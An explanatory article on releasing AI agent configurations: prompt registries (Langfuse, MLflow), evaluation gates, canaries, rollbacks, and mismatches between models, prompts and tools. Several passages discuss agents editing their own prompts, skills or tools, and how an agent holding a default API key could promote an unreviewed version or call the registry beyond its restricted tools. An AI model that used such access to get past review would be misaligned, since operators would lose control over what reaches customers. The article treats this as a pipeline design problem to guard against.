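# Versioning and Releasing Prompts, Skills and Agent Configurations in Production

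## What an agent release contains and how it is shipped

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model decides what to do next. The model reads a request, calls tools such as a database lookup, reads the results, and continues until it finishes the task or hands it to a person. The team that runs an agent usually gets the model from a provider rather than training it, and shapes the agent through the text and settings around the model. The agent configuration is everything that sets the agent's behaviour apart from the model's weights (the numbers fixed by training). Most new versions of an agent are new versions of this configuration. Teams store, test, release and withdraw them using software development methods that were developed for human programmers.

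### The parts of a support agent

Nubank, a digital bank with more than 100 million customers, runs a customer-support agent that handles one kind of question: "Where is my card?" In *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*, Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues (2026) describe how they built it. Six things determine how an agent of this kind behaves.

| Part | What it is | In the support agent |
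|---|---|---|
| Model snapshot | One fixed, dated version of a language model | The version that the team tested |
| System prompt | Standing instructions that the model reads in every conversation | Role, tone, compliance rules, when to call in a human |
| Tool definitions | The name, description and parameters through which the model learns what a tool does and how to call it | Fetch the customer's profile, check a delivery, reissue a card |
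| Skills | Files of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that the agent loads when a task calls for them | The steps for investigating a card that never arrived |
| Settings | Switches and limits, including permissions | How long the model reasons, which actions need confirmation |
| Retrieval index | A searchable store of documents | The bank's help articles |

A team can change any of these without editing the application's program code. *A Practical Guide for Designing, Developing, and Deploying Production-Grade Agentic AI Workflows* (2025) recommends keeping prompts outside the code, partly so that policy staff and subject experts can adjust an agent without a programmer. On the open-source platform that *Agyn* (2026) describes, the next message after an edit runs on the new definition, with no restart. Such an edit changes what customers get, so it is a release even if the programmers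 have shipped nothing.

Changes to a prompt or setting can have large effects. In *Screen Before You Serve*, Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues (2026) tested successive versions of a later Nubank agent on simulated customers and measured how often each version handed a conversation to a human unnecessarily. The first version did so in 22.4% of conversations. The rate rose to 34.0% after the prompt and tool-use policy were revised manually, with the model unchanged. It was 16.0% for another version, whose prompt the team revised with the help of simulated conversations. Changing a single setting can also reduce some failures while increasing others. When the team raised the reasoning effort of one candidate model, Nemotron 3 Super, from none to low, the share of conversations that failed on completeness fell from 60.8% to 18.0%, but the share with failures in retrieving information rose from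 21.2% to 36.4%.

An agent release should include the code behind each tool as well as its description, because both affect how the agent behaves. The model chooses tools by reading their definitions, and small changes in wording can have a large effect. *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025) reports that GPT-4.1, now an old model, used a tool more than seven times as often as an identical one with the original description after a sentence was added praising the tool as the most effective for its purpose. *AT-AT* (2026), which describes a program that rewrites tools after analyzing an agent's past runs, shows the limits of rewording. In one telephone-support task, an agent with rewritten descriptions and an agent with a newly written lookup tool both succeeded, but the first had to ask the customer which line they meant and then query two lines in turn, while the second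 found the right line at once.

A change of model can break an unchanged prompt. When Nubank moved its card agent from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, the agent stopped looking up the customer's data before answering. The prompt had never told it to do so. GPT-4.1 had done it anyway, but GPT-5 followed instructions more strictly. Adding one instruction fixed the problem, and the new version then failed less often than the old one on every criterion except conciseness. Nubank had planned that change, but providers also change models on their own schedule. *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting* (Dingler, 2026) cites a test in which the March 2023 version of GPT-4 got 84% right and the June version got 51% on the same task. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) advises operators to pin the model identifier, log it with every decision, and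 replay recorded scenarios at each update.

The retrieval index is the easiest part to overlook, since a team may refresh its documents routinely without making any decision about the agent. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 355 papers, counts a refresh as maintenance of the agent, with its own checks on the index's content and structure. Dingler likewise groups everything that determines the model's input, together with the model's identity, into one artifact, and counts a change to any piece as a change to the artifact. A release bundle is the exact combination of model snapshot, prompt, tools, skills and index that a team tested and shipped together.

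### From commit to rollback

Software teams have a standard way to move a change from its author to users. In continuous integration, developers merge their work into one shared copy of the code at least daily, and each merge starts an automatic build and test run. Martin Fowler's *Continuous Integration* (2024) contrasts this with a project whose programmers wrote separate units for a couple of years, then spent months fitting them together with no idea when they would finish. According to IEEE's *Continuous integration*, frequent merging exposes conflicts and defects "while they are still cheap to fix". Continuous delivery extends the automation so that the latest version is always ready to release. In continuous deployment, every version that passes the tests goes live without a separate decision.

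Suppose a support specialist at the bank notices that the agent sometimes promises a delivery date without checking. She adds a sentence to the system prompt: look up the delivery record before saying anything about dates. Then she commits the edit, which stores the new text as a version of its own, with her name, the time and a note of her reason, and leaves earlier versions as they were. (Some teams commit to a prompt registry, a store that keeps every version of a prompt and tells applications which one to use.)

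Before the change is merged, a colleague reads it and approves it or sends it back. Fowler has doubts about this step, which came from open-source projects, where maintainers hardly know their contributors. It can hold up a close-knit team for hours or days. Some teams have two programmers write together, so that one reviews while the other types. Either way, a second person sees the edit and can ask the author what it is for.

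The new version then goes through automatic tests, which for an agent form an evaluation gate. It works through a set of test tasks, and the pipeline blocks it unless it scores well enough. Nubank compares each candidate with its current baseline, a version explicitly marked as known to be good, and promotes it only if the scores improve or hold steady. A second language model does the scoring from written criteria. To calibrate the scoring, Nubank had three analysts label real conversations, and an optimizer then rewrote the criteria to bring the model's verdicts closer to theirs. On held-out conversations, the model's accuracy ranged from 73% to 89% across four criteria, so the gate itself makes mistakes.

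Test tasks cover only what somebody thought to include. A shadow run instead gives the new version copies of real requests, and no customer sees its output. However, a shadow agent with access to the real card reissue tool would send out real cards. Nubank's simulations avoid this by inventing both the customers and the results of any tool that changes something, and a batch of 100 simulated conversations takes under ten minutes. The simulations are only roughly realistic. Customers wrote 50 words or fewer in 22.4% of simulated conversations, compared with 89.0% of real ones. The simulations also don't test the banking systems behind the tools. Even so, across four versions that Nubank had already deployed, they identified the same best and worst versions as production data did.

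The specialist's sentence now reaches a few real customers. Google's *Canarying Releases* defines a canary as a partial and time-limited deployment of a change and its evaluation, with the rest of the service as the control. Google attributes most of its incidents to newly pushed programs or configurations, and a canary limits the damage they can do. If a faulty version fails 20% of requests and receives 5% of the traffic, then 0.20 × 0.05 = 1% of all requests fail. These failures are hard to see in the overall error rate but easy to see when the team plots each version separately. Google warns against replacing the old version outright and comparing results before and after, since something else may have changed in the meantime. It also warns against running two canaries at once. Nubank starts new versions at 1–5% of traffic and watches satisfaction scores, errors, escalations to humans,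 and the share of customers who solve their problem without human help.

If the canary's metrics stay acceptable, the team expands it to a full release. This is harder for agents with long tasks, because an update can arrive while they are partway through one. According to Ge and colleagues, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, handled this in its research agent by running the old and new versions side by side while gradually shifting traffic to the new one.

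Monitoring continues after the release. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends that every record of an agent's work include the versions of the model, prompt, tool wrappers and policy in force. Without them, a team may see satisfaction fall and be unable to tell which edit caused it. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, lists this among the common failures in *Prompt and configuration lifecycle management*. When an edit turns out badly, the team performs a rollback, which returns live traffic to an earlier version, normally the baseline. A rollback does not undo actions the agent has already taken, such as mailing cards. AWS recommends that rollbacks take minutes and that teams test the procedure regularly. Rollbacks can be this quick because the old version still exists unchanged, and the team may only need to move a label, a name such as "production" that points to one fixed version.

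### What a text edit does to the tests

Companies that ran trained models, for fraud detection or recommendations, had already adapted this pipeline under the name MLOps (machine-learning operations). LLMOps, the equivalent for language models, kept experiment tracking, evaluation, deployment and monitoring, and added prompt management. *Agentic Configuration Management (ACM)* (Quessadda-Vial, 2026) traces this lineage, and traces baselines and unalterable revisions to the older discipline of software configuration management. An agent may answer the same request differently each time, whereas a conventional trained model, once fixed, generally gives the same score for the same input. Nobody can reliably predict the effect of a prompt edit by reading it, as a programmer often can with a line of code.

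To measure the variation, Yagubyan (*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, 2026) ran six models ten times on each of 19 tasks, with tools that always returned the same result for the same input. The agents mostly called the same tools in the same order (an average similarity of 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1). The arguments they passed varied more (0.69), and the final texts matched exactly less than 5% of the time. Those models date from 2024 and 2025, but newer ones vary too. Bagal, Ganta and Chellingi (*Same Feedback, Different Answer*, 2026) repeatedly asked Claude Opus 4.8 for the main themes in the same 1,000 customer comments. On average, about three quarters of the themes had no counterpart between two runs. A system that drew on stored categories cut that to about a tenth, so the design around the model can remove much of the variation.

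This changes what passing a test means. Fowler's rule for ordinary software is that "99.9% green is still red", so one failing test stops the release. An agent's release check has to compare success rates over many runs, and it works better when it checks which tools the agent called rather than how it worded the reply. In Yagubyan's data, the half of the conditions with the more consistent choice and order of tools had 90.2% correct results, compared with 61.2% for the other half. Variation in the arguments passed to the tools did not predict correctness.

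An edit's effect can be hard to predict from its text. In *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, Commey (2026) added sensible-looking general rules to prompts and retested them on 30 cases per task. On a task that required answers with citations from retrieved documents, one small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, dropped from 26 correct cases to 9. Stricter instructions about output format improved data extraction. Gupta and colleagues hold that, with their modular prompts, a fix to one step of a procedure does not require a retest of the whole. Commey's results may not carry over to that case, because the models are small and old and a change to one step is narrower than a set of general rules. But Nubank's own manual revision, which raised needless transfers from 22.4% to 34.0%, is a reason to run the full suite anyway.

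Dingler notes that tests of ordinary code are almost free to run, while every run of a full prompt evaluation suite costs money. The cost scales with the number of test cases, the samples per case and the model calls per sample, and an author can avoid it by skipping the evaluation. Prompt changes are also poorly documented. *Promptware Engineering* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of real projects in which developers had documented only 21.9% of them. Anyone who wants to know the reason for an undocumented change has to find its author and ask.

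### Three kinds of author

That author may be a program or an agent rather than a person. A prompt optimizer is a program that generates variants of a prompt, scores them and keeps the best. Related programs revise tools, skills or whole agents. An agent-authored change is one that an agent writes, either to its own configuration or to that of another agent it acts for.

Automatically written changes do not all go through the same checks before release. The pipeline in *AgentDevel* (2026) uses an agent's failures to write a single release candidate per round. A gate then checks which previously passing cases now fail and which previously failing cases now pass, and the pipeline promotes or discards the candidate. SkillForge, a system that Ge and colleagues review, also uses failures to edit the agent's skill documents. Its optimizer commits the edited documents as the next version, and Ge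 and colleagues found no separate test that they must pass first.

*Tool-Making and Self-Evolving LLM Agents in Low-Latency Systems* (2026) describes agents that write their own production tools and a monitoring agent that checks them by reading the logs in batches. The monitoring agent flagged one tool that had passed its offline evaluation but returned a high rate of positive results on live data. In this system, deploying a corrected tool or withdrawing it is a configuration change, and the operators have not needed a rollback so far.

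Review is the pipeline step most likely to rely on the author being a person, because reviewers need someone who can explain the edit and answer for it. *AURA* (2026) describes language models that diagnose faults in recommender systems and propose code changes. A named human must own every change that ships, and engineers are free to dismiss the models' suggestions.

The evaluation gate seems to work the same for an agent that edits its own prompt as for any other author, as long as the agent cannot also edit the tests. Fowler imagines an imp who may alter the program but not the tests, and calls a test suite sound if the imp can do no damage without making a test fail. Canaries also depend on how quickly new versions arrive. Google advises running one at a time and shortening each if a team releases, say, 20 times a day, but a program can write 20 versions in a morning.

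## Langfuse and MLflow: how a prompt registry works

A team with ten prompts can keep them in a configuration file instead of a prompt registry. According to Langfuse's *How to organize, version, and test hundreds of prompts*, that stops working at a few hundred prompts, when engineers, product managers and subject experts are all editing them. At that point, nobody knows which prompt serves which feature, and a small wording fix reaches every user at once. Langfuse is a platform for building and monitoring applications that use language models, and it includes a prompt registry. MLflow, an open-source machine-learning platform, has one registry for trained models and another for prompts. Comparing MLflow's two registries shows which records depend on where a version came from.

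### From a saved edit to a live prompt

Suppose the bank's support team keeps its prompt in Langfuse, and version 6 is live. When the specialist adds her sentence about checking the delivery record, writes a short message and saves, Langfuse stores the result as version 7. Versions are immutable, so if she then fixes a typo, the correction becomes version 8. Each version can also hold the model name, the temperature (a setting for how much the output varies), the output format and the tool definitions, so changing the model also creates a new version. The version doesn't include the tools' code or the retrieval index, so it is only part of a release bundle.

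Saving version 7 doesn't change anything for customers. Langfuse moves the label "latest" to the new version, but the application fetches the prompt by name and by default gets the version labelled "production", which is still version 6. To deploy version 7, someone moves "production" to it, in the web interface or with one function call. To roll back, they move the label back. The code contains no version number, so neither step needs a code release.

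According to Langfuse's *Prompt Version Control*, if an application requests a label that no version has, Langfuse returns an error instead of substituting "production" or "latest". A misspelled label therefore causes a visible failure rather than quietly giving customers the wrong prompt.

Teams can define other labels, such as "staging" for a test environment or "prod-a" and "prod-b" for an experiment. The application, not Langfuse, divides the traffic. For a 5% canary, it fetches the new version's label for 5% of requests. If the application also attaches the prompt to each model call, Langfuse can report cost, response time and evaluation scores separately for each version.

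The text of a fixed version can change in one way, through a reference to shared text. When many prompts need the same compliance paragraph, a team can store it once and refer to it from each prompt. If the reference uses the paragraph's "production" label, the prompts pick up a new paragraph as soon as someone moves that label. Version 7 of a prompt may then differ on Friday from the version 7 that the team tested on Monday, although nobody has edited it. Referring to the paragraph by version number prevents this, but then the team has to edit every dependent prompt when the paragraph changes.

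### How long a rollback takes

Servers keep a copy of the prompt in an in-memory cache instead of requesting it from Langfuse every time. By default, they treat the copy as fresh for 60 seconds. The first request after that still gets the old copy while the server downloads the current version in the background. According to Langfuse's *I'm not seeing the latest version of my prompt. Why?*, a server therefore needs two fetches after the 60 seconds before it uses the new version.

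The delay is longest when a server refreshes its copy just before the team moves the label back. That copy stays fresh for 60 seconds. If the server never waits longer than *g* seconds between requests, the next request comes at most *g* seconds after the copy expires and still gets the bad prompt. The request after that gets the restored prompt, so the server switches within 60 + 2*g* seconds, plus a fraction of a second for the fetch.

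On a server with at least one request per second, that is about 62 seconds. If gaps between requests can last ten minutes, it is 21 minutes. A server that has been idle all night will use the withdrawn prompt for its first request in the morning.

On busy servers whose cached copies expire at evenly spread times, about half of the requests in the first minute after a rollback still get the bad version, or about 500 at 1,000 requests a minute. The rollback is not instant, but it fits AWS's advice that rollbacks should take minutes.

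A team can shorten the delay by reducing the cache time. With a cache time of ten seconds, a busy server would switch versions in about twelve seconds without making users wait longer, because the cache refreshes in the background. Turning the cache off removes the delay but adds a network call to every fetch. In Langfuse's *Caching of Prompts in Client SDKs*, a test of 1,000 uncached fetches averaged 39 milliseconds per fetch, and the slowest took 410. Langfuse recommends turning the cache off only outside production. The cache also keeps running servers working if Langfuse is down, but a rollback can't reach them during the outage.

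### Who may move "production"

Moving the "production" label releases a prompt version, so the right to move it matters more than the right to edit. Pakzad (2025), in *Protected prompt labels*, announced a way to separate the two rights. Once a project admin or owner protects a label, users with the viewer or member role can't move or delete it. Members can still write new versions and label them "staging". Admins and owners can still move the label or turn off its protection. Langfuse's Hobby and Core plans do not include the feature. Protection doesn't help an application that fetches "latest", because every saved version then goes live.

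An agent usually connects with an API key, a secret code that identifies a program, and Langfuse does not tie its keys to users. A project key can read and write everything in the project unless the person who creates it chooses narrower permissions. In November 2025, Langfuse (2025) released five tools that let agents manage prompts: two read prompts, two create versions and one moves labels. The tools that make changes were on by default, and Langfuse advised teams that wanted read-only access to restrict the list of tools in the agent's own software. This doesn't change the key's permissions, so an agent that can run commands and read the key could still call Langfuse directly.

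Without protection, an agent with a default key can write version 8 and move "production" to it, and customers can be using it about a minute later even if nobody has read it.

It is less clear whether a key can move a protected label, because Langfuse defines the protection rule by user role and a key has no role. Langfuse suggests full-access keys for admin scripts that manage keys, members and project settings, which is more than the member role allows. A team should test this with its agent's key before relying on the protection.

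An agent that only uses prompts can have a key with "Application" permissions, which cover fetching prompts and sending logs. An agent that writes prompts can have a key to a separate staging project, since a project key works in only one project. A person then exports the chosen version and imports it into the production project, where it arrives without the "production" label.

### What MLflow kept from its model registry

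A trained model is a large file of numbers, and nobody can tell how it was made by reading it. MLflow's model registry therefore records each version's lineage, meaning the training run or notebook that produced it, with the data and parameters. A team can look up why two versions differ and, in principle, train either one again. Versions have numbers, tags such as "validation_status: approved", and aliases, MLflow's word for labels.

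Databricks, which offers MLflow as a managed service, used to track models through stages such as "Staging" and "Production". According to Databricks' *Migrate workflows and models to Unity Catalog*, several versions could be in one stage at once, and a request for that stage returned the newest. Moving a version to another stage required a person's approval. Databricks has since replaced stages with aliases, which each point to one version, and with deployment jobs, which start whenever a new version appears. A deployment job can evaluate the version and then deploy it, with human approval in between if the team wants it.

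MLflow's *Prompt Registry* carries over the versions, aliases and tags, but the lineage changes.

| | Trained model | Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Version | A number that rises with each new model | A number that rises with each new text |
| Pointer to the live version | Alias, such as "champion" | Alias, such as "production" |
| Where the version came from | Link to the run or notebook, with data and parameters | Optional message, optional author tag |
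| How it performed | Tags such as "pre_deploy_checks: PASSED" | Tags, and links to evaluations and logged requests |

A handwritten prompt has no training run, so the commit message is the only record of why its author wrote or changed it. The other links record which requests used each version and how it scored, which can show that version 7 works better than version 6.

MLflow's prompt versions are also less fixed than Langfuse's. Users can't change a version's text, but they can change the model name and settings stored with it without changing the version number. MLflow presents this as a convenient way to correct mistakes, but it means that "version 4" may refer to one model in March and another in April. Servers may even use different models or settings for the same version at the same time, because MLflow by default lets a server cache a numbered version indefinitely, on the assumption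 that versions don't change.

When a prompt optimizer writes the prompt, MLflow logs a run by default. The source code of its optimization function shows that the run records the scores before and after, the optimizer's name and parameters, and links to the prompt versions it produced. This is close to what the model registry holds for a trained model. The function then registers the new version with its name, text and model settings, but without a message or an author tag. Someone who looks only at the prompt's history will find no explanation for the new version, and has to know that the run exists.

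Databricks' *MLflow Prompt Optimization (beta)* lists this automatic registration as a benefit. Registering versions this way is harmless if the application loads the prompt through a "production" alias. But an application that loads a prompt from MLflow by name alone gets the newest version, whereas in Langfuse it would get "production". An optimizer's output could therefore reach customers the next time the application refreshes its copy, even if nobody promoted it. Teams that let programs register versions should load prompts by alias.

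Databricks' *Prompt Registry reference* also includes a short function that prepares for rollbacks by saving the current version under the alias "production-previous" before moving "production" to the new one. This works for one bad release, but after two in a row, "production-previous" points to the first bad one. Frequent releases make this more likely, so the rollback target should be a baseline under an alias that routine releases don't move.

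### Repository or registry

The older arrangement is to keep prompts in the code repository, usually in Git. The best reason to do this is that prompts and code depend on each other. If a new prompt expects the customer's order number, the code has to supply it. In a repository, the team can make both edits in one change, have one colleague review it, and reverse it as a whole. With a registry, someone can return the prompt to version 6 while the code still supplies what version 7 needed. A repository also gives the team a single history to search when something breaks.

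MLflow's *Manage Prompt Lifecycles* says that the history of any one prompt is hard to follow in Git because a project has many prompts among its other files. This is true of prompts embedded in program files, but if each prompt has its own file, Git can list the changes to a single prompt.

Speed is a better argument for a registry. Agenta's *CI/CD for LLM Prompts* (2026) points out that someone improving a prompt might try ten variations in an hour. If each one needs a pull request (a proposed change that colleagues review before it joins the shared code) and a full release of the application, people stop experimenting. But Agenta sells a registry, so it has an interest in making this argument, and only the variation that the team decides to release needs a review. Langfuse also points out that the person who knows how a prompt should read often can't change it without an engineer, and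 that problem is harder to dismiss.

A prompt registry can be combined with Git. In one of Agenta's designs, people write and test prompts in the registry, and pressing "deploy" opens a pull request in the repository. Engineers review it, and the normal release process ships the change. Agenta recommends this design for regulated industries and says the delay is minutes. Langfuse can copy each prompt version into Git, but the registry still determines which version customers get, so rejecting the copy in Git would not stop a release.

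A registry lets non-engineers edit prompts without Git, but coding agents don't need that because they can open a pull request as easily as they can call a registry. Langfuse's *Agentic Prompt Management* describes agents that work on the prompt library while they edit the application's code, so both edits could go through the same review. A registry also allows a rollback in about a minute, which matters at least as much when agents write the prompts. It would be sensible to require a pull request for every new version an agent writes and let the merge move the label, while people on call could still move it back by hand.

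### How teams manage prompts in practice

The best evidence on how people change prompts comes from open-source projects. *Prompting in the Wild* (Tafreshipour, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) examines 1,262 prompt changes in 243 GitHub repositories. It starts from a dataset of prompts in 20,598 Python projects, keeps projects with at least 50 stars, ten contributors and six months of activity, and compares successive versions of each prompt up to August 2024.

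Developers rarely explained these changes. Of 931 commit messages (the notes that developers attach to saved changes), 204 mentioned the prompt at all, the 21.9% that Chen and colleagues cite. Of those, 142 were as vague as "Update prompts". Only 62, or about 7% of all the messages, gave any specifics about the change or its purpose. A language model picked out the messages that mentioned prompts, so the exact share is uncertain, but it is so low that errors in that step would not change the finding much.

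Prompts also tended to grow. Additions made up 30.1% of the edits and removals 8.8%. Some edits contradicted existing text. In one project, the prompt told the model to generate code in chunks of 400 lines. A developer changed this to 150 but left a later line that asked for the next 400. A language model flagged 205 possible contradictions, and Tafreshipour and colleagues confirmed 15 of them.

The researchers also tried to check whether prompt edits had their intended effect. Of 101 projects with documented prompt changes, only seven had test cases or example inputs that the researchers could use. The model's responses changed as intended in four of the seven, didn't change in two, and changed in an unintended way in one. Seven cases are too few to estimate a failure rate, and the lack of usable tests in the other 94 projects is more telling.

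In one sample, about 60% of the commits that changed a prompt were adding a feature, which suggests that prompts and code often change together. This supports keeping prompts in the code repository rather than in a registry, but only weakly. A language model classified the commits, using a method that was 51% accurate in earlier work, and the sample contains only prompts that were already in repositories.

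*Prompts as Software Engineering Artifacts* (Villamizar, Fischbach and colleagues, 2025) reports similarly informal habits, though for a different kind of prompt. It surveyed 74 software professionals in May 2025, about half of them in Germany. Only 11% regularly reused prompts, and 46% never did. Thirty-four respondents followed no guidelines, 26 had their own, and only three followed their organization's standards. More than 85% refined their prompts at least sometimes, and 68% stopped when the output seemed good enough.

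These were mostly prompts for programming help, which people often write once and throw away. A team may handle a customer-facing agent's prompt much more carefully. Villamizar and colleagues also recruited respondents through their professional networks and LinkedIn, and 31% were researchers.

Neither study covered prompts in a registry, so they can't show whether a registry helps. It may not lead to better explanations of changes, because MLflow makes the commit message optional and someone who writes "Update prompts" in Git can write the same in a registry.

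### When a program fills in the fields

When a program writes a prompt, the author is no longer the person who can explain the text, so a useful record would name the program and its version, and separately the person responsible for running it. In Langfuse, audit logs on the Enterprise plan record the user or API key behind each change. If several scripts share a key, the log doesn't show which one moved a label, so each program should have its own key. In MLflow, the author is a free-text tag that the program can set to anything or omit.

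The commit message matters when a person edits a prompt because their reasons are usually not written down anywhere else. An optimizer picks a prompt because it scored best on certain tasks, so a link to the run, with its scores and test data, explains the choice better than a sentence could. When an agent edits a prompt, a reviewer can't check its reason from the message alone, even though the agent can easily write a fluent one, probably more detailed than most on GitHub. A link to the failed conversations that led to the edit would let the reviewer see whether the problem was real and whether the edit addresses it.

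The parent version, the one an edit started from, becomes more important when programs edit prompts. With a single human editor, it is nearly always the previous number, so a registry can do without recording it, and MLflow doesn't list it among a prompt's main attributes. But an optimizer might start from version 3 and run overnight while colleagues save versions 4 to 7, one of which adds a legal warning. In the morning the optimizer registers version 8, which has the highest number and perhaps the best score but lacks the warning. Comparing it with version 7 would suggest that someone deleted the warning on purpose, while comparing it with version 3 would show that the warning wasn't in the prompt the optimizer started from.

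## AWS's agent guidance: releasing model, prompt, tools and index together

Restoring an earlier version of a prompt from a prompt registry leaves the model, the tools' code and the retrieval index unchanged. AWS's Agentic AI Lens (2026), the part of its Well-Architected guidance on agents, covers more of the configuration.

AWS's *Implement agent behavior versioning and rollback capabilities* recommends versioning an agent's configuration, including its system prompt, tool permissions, decision boundaries and escalation thresholds. For the bank's card agent, a tool permission lets it reissue cards, a decision boundary might allow one reissue per customer without approval, and an escalation threshold might send the conversation to a person after two failed lookups. AWS also recommends giving every version a number, a description of the change, an author and a link to its evaluation results.

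Changing something else can alter the effect of these limits. AWS's *Prompt, agent, and model lifecycle management* gives the example of a support agent whose new model interprets "escalate" differently, so tickets disappear and nobody notices until users complain.

AWS gives no data to show that teams that follow this advice have fewer or shorter incidents, and it sells the products it names for most of the steps.

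### Which version to return to

AWS tells teams to designate a baseline version and roll back to that, because the previous version may be an hour old and unproven. Suppose the bank releases version 8 of its agent at nine o'clock and version 9, which only corrects a typo, at ten. At eleven, customers complain about a fault introduced in version 8. Rolling back to the previous version would restore version 8, which still has the fault. However, AWS's advice is inconsistent, because in *Implement CI/CD pipelines tailored to agentic system deployment*, automated rollback restores the previous version.

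AWS also doesn't specify how long a version must run before it can become the baseline. The wait should be longer than faults usually take to show up. For example, if wrong advice about fees only shows up in weekly complaint figures, one day without visible problems is weak evidence that the version works.

The target for restoring the baseline is under five minutes, and either a person or an alarm on a quality metric can start the rollback. AWS advises teams to rehearse it every quarter, because a procedure written six months ago and never run may not work. Even a prompt rollback can miss the target. With Langfuse's default cache, a server that goes more than two minutes between requests may take over five minutes to switch to the restored prompt.

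The five minutes start when the team decides to revert, and deciding can take much longer. Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026) describes a network incident that began at 20:30 on September 30, 2026. Engineers identified the responsible change at 23:55, started rolling it back at 01:15 and finished at 02:15. Some gateways had recovered more than three hours earlier because they automatically loaded a known-good configuration stored locally. A team can switch a prompt much faster than Microsoft can change a network, but finding the cause may take just as long. With a baseline, the team can restore the whole agent first and look for the cause afterwards.

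### One tested combination out of 81

If the model, prompt, tools and index each have three live versions, there are 81 possible combinations, and the team may have tested only one. If so, changing any one component produces one of eight (4 × 2) untested combinations. AWS's *Evolve agent prompts, tool calls, and configurations to reflect evolving business needs* recommends deploying prompts independently of application code. This makes such changes easy and speeds up editing, but it also lets the prompts and code become mismatched.

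Suppose version 6 of the bank's prompt tells the agent to look up deliveries with the parameter `customer_id`. The agent sometimes tells customers with two cards about the wrong one, so on Tuesday the platform team replaces that parameter with `order_id`. The prompt's owners release version 7, which finds the order first. On Thursday they discover that version 7 promises refunds the bank doesn't give, so someone moves the "production" label back to version 6, which had worked for weeks.

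The model now reads a prompt that names `customer_id` and a tool definition that lists only `order_id`. If it follows the prompt, the tool rejects the call, and the agent may keep retrying until it reaches its limit. The model may instead put the customer's number in the `order_id` field. That call has the right form, so no error appears, but the tool finds no such order and the agent tells the customer that no card is on its way.

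The blog post *The Rollback That Couldn't* (tianpan.co, 2026) describes a similar case involving a renamed tool and explains why such faults are hard to diagnose. The prompt team tests the current prompt with the current tools and finds nothing wrong, while the platform team replays the tool calls and finds them all valid.

Kim and Kang (2026), in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, produced a fault of this kind with real software. They used GitHub's server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard through which agents discover and call tools on separate servers. One of its tools creates code repositories. If a call doesn't specify who may see the repository, version 1.4 makes it private and version 1.3 makes it public. A model read the definition from version 1.4 and wrote a call with only a name. The researchers then rolled the server back to version 1.3 before the call ran.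 Every call they held during the rollback came out as a request for a public repository, although both versions accept it as valid. (The test recorded the requests without creating anything.)

For tools that a team runs itself, tianpan.co's *Tool Schema Deprecation* (2026) recommends only adding to a definition, never renaming or removing anything. In the bank's case, `customer_id` would have to keep working for as long as the bank might roll back to a version that mentions it.

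Additions carry a different risk because they can give an agent new capabilities. *SchemaCaps* (2026) compared successive releases of MCP servers and found 580 changes to tool definitions that kept every old call valid. Of these, 84 (14.5%) widened what an agent could do, for instance by letting it name a file path on the local machine. Two packages account for 62 of the 84, so the rate for a typical server is uncertain. Still, a team should check permissions even when an update breaks nothing.

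### The Azure Front Door outage

Azure Front Door routes internet traffic to many of Microsoft's services and its customers' websites. On October 29, 2025, a faulty configuration change disrupted it worldwide for nearly nine hours (InfoQ, 2025), severely slowing Microsoft 365, Xbox Live and thousands of customer sites.

*Azure Front Door* (Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla, 2025), Microsoft's own account, describes a control system that translates customers' settings into configuration data, which servers around the world then load. New data goes to a few sites first and then out in waves, and each stage must stay within limits on errors and delay. When a rollout finishes, the system saves the data as its "last known good" copy for automatic rollbacks.

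That day, a sequence of customer changes across two versions of the control system produced data that the servers couldn't handle. The servers loaded it and reported success, but crashed later when a background process cleaning up old data hit a bug in the code that tracks which data is still in use. By then the new data had passed every check, spread worldwide and updated the last known good copy. The crashed servers had to reload hundreds of thousands of configurations from scratch, which took about four and a half hours.

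A staged rollout can catch a fault between two versions only if the combination occurs at an early stage and fails before that stage ends. *The Rollback Is the Product* (paddo, 2026) notes that Azure had staged rollout and a known-good copy but no test that covered both versions at once. Microsoft has since extended its tests to changes that span versions. It also made servers process new data fully before they report success, so that faults appear within ten seconds at each stage. Extra stages and waiting time lengthened a worldwide rollout from 5–10 minutes to about 45 minutes.

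The saved copy counted as "good" only because its rollout had finished. A separately designated baseline would have survived the update, although the servers would still have needed hours to reload. Microsoft now lets its engineers revert to any earlier known-good copy with one click.

An agent team could also test combinations. Four components with three versions each produce 54 pairs of versions across components. Each test covers six pairs, so nine well-chosen combinations cover them all. Testing and releasing a single combination takes one evaluation run instead of nine. During a canary, when two releases are live at once, each conversation should stay on the release where it started. In Kim and Kang's tests, keeping each session on the same server version removed the mismatch.

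### A manifest for the support agent

AWS comes closest to a release bundle when it advises teams to version all deployment artifacts and tag each set with the ID of the pipeline run that produced it. A team can write such a set down as a manifest, a small file that lists every part. For text, the manifest can hold a hash, a short code that a program computes from the content and that changes if the content does. A manifest for the bank's agent might contain these entries:

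| Part | Entry in the manifest | What can change or end it |
|---|---|---|
| Release | support-agent 42, based on 41 | Nothing |
| Model snapshot | `claude-sonnet-5-5` | Retirement, no earlier than September 28, 2027 |
| Prompt | Version 7, hash 9f2c | Nothing, if the bank stores the text |
| Bank's own tools | Delivery lookup: definition hash 41ab, code build 310 | The bank's platform team |
| Remote tool | Courier's tracking tool: definition hash c07e | The courier |
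| Skills | Missing card, version 12 | An agent that may edit them |
| Retrieval index | Built December 4, 2026, 02:00 | The next nightly build |
| Settings | Low reasoning effort; one reissue without approval; hand over after two failed lookups | The bank, or a provider that withdraws a setting |
| Evaluation result | Test suite 18: 91% passed, baseline 90% | A change to any other part |

The "production" label then points to the manifest instead of the prompt, so moving the label changes every part the bank controls at once. A prompt edit creates a new manifest with one changed entry and a new evaluation result. It needs no code release, but the evaluation gate tests the whole bundle.

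The delivery tool has both a definition hash and a build number because its code can change while its definition stays the same. Kim and Kang tested two versions of DBHub, a database tool, that look alike to the model. In read-only mode, the newer version refuses a call that would change data, but the older version carries it out.

The bank should keep the prompt's text as well as its ID. In June 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down its hosted prompts on November 30, and told developers to move the prompts into their own code. After that date, the bank couldn't retrieve a hosted prompt from a manifest that listed only its ID.

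### Models that providers retire

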